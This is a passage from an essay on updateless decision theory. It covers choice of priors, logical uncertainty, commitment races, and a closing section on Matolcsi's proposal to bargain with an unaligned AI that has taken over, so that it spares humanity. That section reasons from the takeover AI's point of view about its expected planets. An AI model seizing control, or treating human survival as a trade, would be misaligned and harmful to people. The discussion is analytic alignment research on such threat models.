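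The defender of the prior has to accept the odder conclusion that you should collect bottle caps even though you know nobody will ever make music in return. Like the even split between A and B, this conclusion requires a nosy utility function, so a person can fully accept UDT and still turn Omega down.

One reader rejected UDT on similar grounds in a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi's post about bargains between possible worlds. The reader cared only about the real world. The usual argument for acting as if one cared about worlds that don't exist is that a rational agent should be consistent over time, but the reader saw no independent reason to accept that requirement.

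Another participant found this position puzzling and asked why someone who cares only about the real world would ever want to bind their later self, who wants the same thing and knows more about which world is real. The commenter answered with the case of a driver who rescues a traveller from the desert only after predicting that the traveller will pay on reaching a cash machine. Being someone who will pay benefits the traveller in the desert, but once they reach the cash machine, they only lose money by paying. This explains why the traveller would want to commit, but it gives a traveller who never committed no reason to pay, and Armstrong would say that no such reason exists.

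Which agents do better depends on which worlds we count. In the music world, people who refuse the deal have 1 more unit of music than people who accept. Across both worlds, the deal produces 2 more units of music than refusal. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes between a strategy that is best given the agent's uncertainty when it chooses and one that in fact leaves the agent better off. Armstrong and the defender of the prior both care about the first kind of strategy, but they disagree about whether the agent must itself have had that uncertainty at some moment when it could have acted.

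### How far back the prior should reach

If the compromise depends on the prior, someone still has to choose the point in time from which to take that prior. Gloor mentions two possible starting points. One is the moment when a person first understands decision theory well enough to see the benefits of being updateless. The other is a "logical prior", which would exclude even what can be deduced about how easy each set of values is to serve. Gloor admits that he doesn't understand how this is supposed to work. Armstrong's case suggests taking the prior from before birth.

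The choice can reverse the result. Suppose one of the two brothers has had a small appetite since childhood. By the time he learns any decision theory, he therefore gives himself only a 20% chance of being the hungrier one at a future dinner.

| When he takes his prior from | His chance of being hungrier | Half each | Whole pizza to the hungrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before birth | 50% | 3.5 | 5 |
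| First understanding decision theory | 20% | 2.6 | 2 |
| At dinner | 0% | 2 | 0 |

He gains from the generous plan only if his chance is above 2/7, or about 29%. His brother, with an 80% chance, expects 8 from that plan and 4.4 from halves, so he prefers it.

Gloor sees no true original position from which everyone could agree, except in the extreme case of a logical prior. Even people who have hardly thought about the priorities of different value systems probably have a rough idea whether their own would gain or lose from an updateless compromise. If agents can't communicate and one commits because it has a good feeling about being on the winning side, its choice is no evidence that agents without that feeling will commit too. The likely winners then make sacrifices and get nothing back from the likely losers, which is worse than an ordinary refusal.

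He also doubts that humans could carry out such a compromise once they knew they had lost. He is still willing to commit to honouring any past commitment that he later concludes would have been rational. This leaves the starting point to be chosen later, so it may be less harmless than it seems.

If you start before birth, you also have to decide which people you could have been. Armstrong's example doesn't show this difficulty, because Omega supplies the even odds and says who the other person would have been. Without Omega, someone with your parents and different genes may be a plausible candidate. Evidence could hardly settle whether an alien bottle-cap collector is one too, yet the answer determines whom you have to serve.

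An agent that decides as if it were ignorant of logical facts faces a different problem, because it needs logic to work out what to do. Martín Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), describes a version of the counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin toss with the parity of the trillionth digit of pi. An agent that doesn't know the digit expects to gain by committing to pay. If it learns the digit and acts on it, it loses that gain, but knowing more mathematics also helps with many other problems. Soto notes that if the agent knew it would need the digit only for a question on a quiz show, it could commit to calculating it there and forgetting it afterwards. Agents usually can't foresee where a piece of knowledge will be useful.

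Armstrong has a version with an easier calculation, in which Omega asks for $100 because 17 × 19 = 323 and the agent is briefly unsure of the product. He thinks the agent should obviously check before deciding whether to commit. This is less obvious on his own principles, because if the agent really gave both answers even odds, committing before it checked would be worth $4,950 at the usual stakes, and the profit motive would favour it. He could reply that Omega's request already shows what the answer is, so the agent was never really uncertain.

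A commenter on Soto's post proposed that an agent update on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it could still cooperate in the realistic cases. It would lose money in a mugging based on pi, but the commenter didn't expect such muggings to be common.

Soto objected that philosophers have long doubted whether there is a sharp distinction between what we learn by reasoning and what we learn by observing. The commenter replied that an agent with a definite prior over universes and a definite channel for observations can make the distinction for itself. This is a good answer for one agent acting alone, but a compromise also requires the other agents to draw the distinction in the same place. Soto doubted that they all would, because some might profit by exploiting those who update on their calculations.

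### Commitments from incompatible priors

Suppose the music lover and the bottle-cap collector are both willing to judge the deal from before birth, but each thinks that someone with their own values had an 80% chance of being born. Each then expects −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 from the deal, so both refuse. They would both have accepted if they had shared a prior that gave the music lover between a 25% and 75% chance of being born.

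Soto thinks this kind of mismatch would be common even among superintelligences, AIs far more capable than humans. He gives a probability below 50% that most of them could step behind roughly the same veil of ignorance to trade with each other. His objection doesn't affect the original mugging, where the agent only has to agree with itself.

When agents' interests conflict, being updateless can be harmful. Suppose each driver in the game of Chicken from *Open-minded updatelessness* starts out 95% sure that the other will give way to someone who has committed to daring. If a crash is worth −10, each driver expects −0.5 from committing and −1 from swerving. Both therefore make the best choice by their own priors, which is to commit, and they crash.

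More thought might have corrected those priors, but each driver has a reason not to let further thought affect its choice. If it learns that the other won't give way, it will want to swerve, and an opponent who can predict this will refuse to swerve. It therefore seems better to commit before thinking any further, which leads to what is known as a commitment race. An agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

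Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, replied that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because learning only lets it respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said his description of agents as scared of information was a caricature. But he said the past self still has to decide which information should change the agent's actions, and different priors lead to different decisions. He knew of no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge on beliefs that let them coordinate.

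Another commenter thought that updateless agents couldn't race, since a slow calculation only discovers what the agent was always going to decide. Soto replied that neither agent knows the result in advance. While an agent is still calculating, it can believe that committing now would influence the other's decision, and this belief is enough to start a race.

Someone else suggested standing up to bullies. If your opponent has committed to daring, you also dare, just often enough to make it regret the commitment. If the fair arrangement is a coin toss to decide who swerves, each driver's expected payoff is −0.5. The bully expects less than that if you dare with a probability above 5%. At 5%, your own expected payoff falls from −1 to −1.45, a modest loss that is worth accepting if the policy discourages bullying. Soto liked the idea but pointed out that it works only on opponents who share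 your view of what is fair. Another agent might have committed to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from its own.

Greater intelligence doesn't clearly help either. Soto compares the problem to beating a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve. Smarter agents can find better ways both to coordinate and to trick each other.

He thinks competition might favour agents that update, for the same reason that gamblers who stake a fraction of their money on each bet tend to outlast those who stake everything on the best odds. An updateless agent bets everything on its prior. But agents that update may lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them, so competition could favour either kind.

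Macé and colleagues would let agents revise a prior that left out a relevant possibility, which removes some of the danger in committing early. Soto thinks this only helps to find commitments that look safe, and that the conflict between learning and holding firm remains. A commenter defended the proposal by arguing that if an agent knows of specific ways in which others could exploit its willingness to revise, it can include them in the revised prior, and it may then be best by that prior to stop revising. If the agent knows of none, the commenter argued, it seems arbitrary to assume that revision will do harm. This is a fair defence of the proposal as advice to one agent, but two agents that follow it could still end up with different priors.

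### Insurance between possible worlds

Matolcsi proposes a deal between worlds where humans build a superintelligent AI that shares their goals and worlds where their AI doesn't share their goals and takes over. Humans in the successful worlds would run simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. If the AI in a simulation took over but left its people alive on their planet, the humans would give it 10 planets outside the simulation. An AI that had taken over a real planet couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to spare the people there.

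An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible loses one planet by sparing humans if the world is real, and gains 10 if it is a simulation. If *s* is the probability that the AI is in a simulation, its expected gain from sparing them is 10*s* − (1 − *s*) planets, which is positive when *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

The proposal uses Armstrong's exception for agents that might be simulations. The AI researcher Nate Soares, whose views the post criticises, replied that the simulations add nothing to the argument. He said an AI that cares about the whole of reality would consider how much the surviving humans can offer it and how much of reality they control, regardless of how many copies of it are in simulations. Matolcsi accepted this for an AI that follows UDT and maximises expected utility, but he thought the first AI to take over might reason in some other way, and that simulations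 would be a way to influence it that takes few resources.

Without the simulations, only a trade with worlds where things went better remains. Whether those worlds exist is partly a question of physics. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If humans succeed in some branches, an AI that took over in another could trade with them.

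Soares pointed out that a 20% chance of success doesn't mean that humans succeed in 20% of the branches, because people are partly unsure how hard the problem is. If it is too hard for a civilisation like ours, nearly every branch that starts from the present fails. He calculated that if success requires 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, humans in the successful branches would struggle to trade everything they owned for a single star for humans in the failed ones.

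The value of the offer therefore also depends on which facts the AI's prior already includes. Suppose the AI still acts on the uncertainty that people had before anyone knew how hard the problem was, with a 20% chance of success. Sparing humanity is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 planets. If the AI weighs only branches that exist, and the successful ones have a share of 2⁻⁷⁵, it gives up a planet and can expect almost nothing in return. To accept, it would have to care about worlds that the facts of computer science rule out, much as in the mugging based on pi. Soares's objection is strong against an AI that has updated on those facts, but much weaker against one that hasn't.

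Matolcsi saw no reason to count only branches that split off from the present. A civilisation that split off 200 years ago could also contribute. Soares agreed that going back 50 years helps a great deal, because quantum events over that time can change which people are born. But the further back the split, the more failed worlds the survivors have to rescue, and the less reason they have to regard the victims as versions of themselves.

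Matolcsi also thought the figure of 2⁻⁷⁵ was inconsistent with Soares's decision to work on AI safety. Quantum events can influence whether a researcher falls ill for a month, so if those events hardly affect the chance of success, a month of research hardly does either. Soares answered that the figure marked the point at which survivors would no longer have enough resources to trade for a star, and wasn't meant as an estimate of humanity's chances. He still guessed that saving a doomed world from its present state would take more than 75 such coincidences, but said that people's reasons to act come from the worlds where their choices matter.

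Several commenters preferred an insurance pool that includes aliens, in which civilisations that succeed would give planets to the AIs that took over everywhere else. If one in a thousand succeeds and each of those AIs receives 10 planets, every survivor would give up 9,990 planets, a tiny part of what it could control. Soares objected that failures are probably correlated, so there may be no survivors to contribute, even if the average contribution looks small. He also objected that the offer would have to compete with others, since an AI in another doomed world might want to trade for the same last planet.

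Humans who have already succeeded would also need a reason to give up planets. Armstrong's argument doesn't quite apply to them, because people alive now exist before the outcome and could commit. At even odds, the deal is good by their prior if they value saving the people on Earth more than the best use of 10 planets. Matolcsi thinks saving them is worth more, though he grants that a utilitarian who values resources in proportion to their quantity would disagree. He wanted to commit now because he suspected that his future self, safe and a million years older, would find that he was such a utilitarian after all.

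One commenter compared this to a child who vows to spend all his adult income on comic books, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend one part in a hundred million of his money on action figures. The commenter was not convinced, because people today value extra money less the more they have, while every planet given up might matter to a future utilitarian. Someone then asked the commenter, who had supported UDT, why a future self would follow UDT when doing so no longer benefited it. The commenter no longer fully endorsed the theory, but said that a future self would follow it only if it concluded that UDT was right, not because of an earlier commitment.

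After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew one of his objections. He had argued that simulators couldn't work out which AIs really existed, so they would mostly make offers to AIs that didn't. He now accepted that they could wait until a real alien species nearby was about to build a dangerous AI. But in that case, he thought, they might as well reveal themselves and trade with the AI for the species' survival. He also doubted that most of these rescuers would be acting to keep a bargain. People who say they would rescue doomed aliens don't usually make it a condition that the aliens would have done the same for them.
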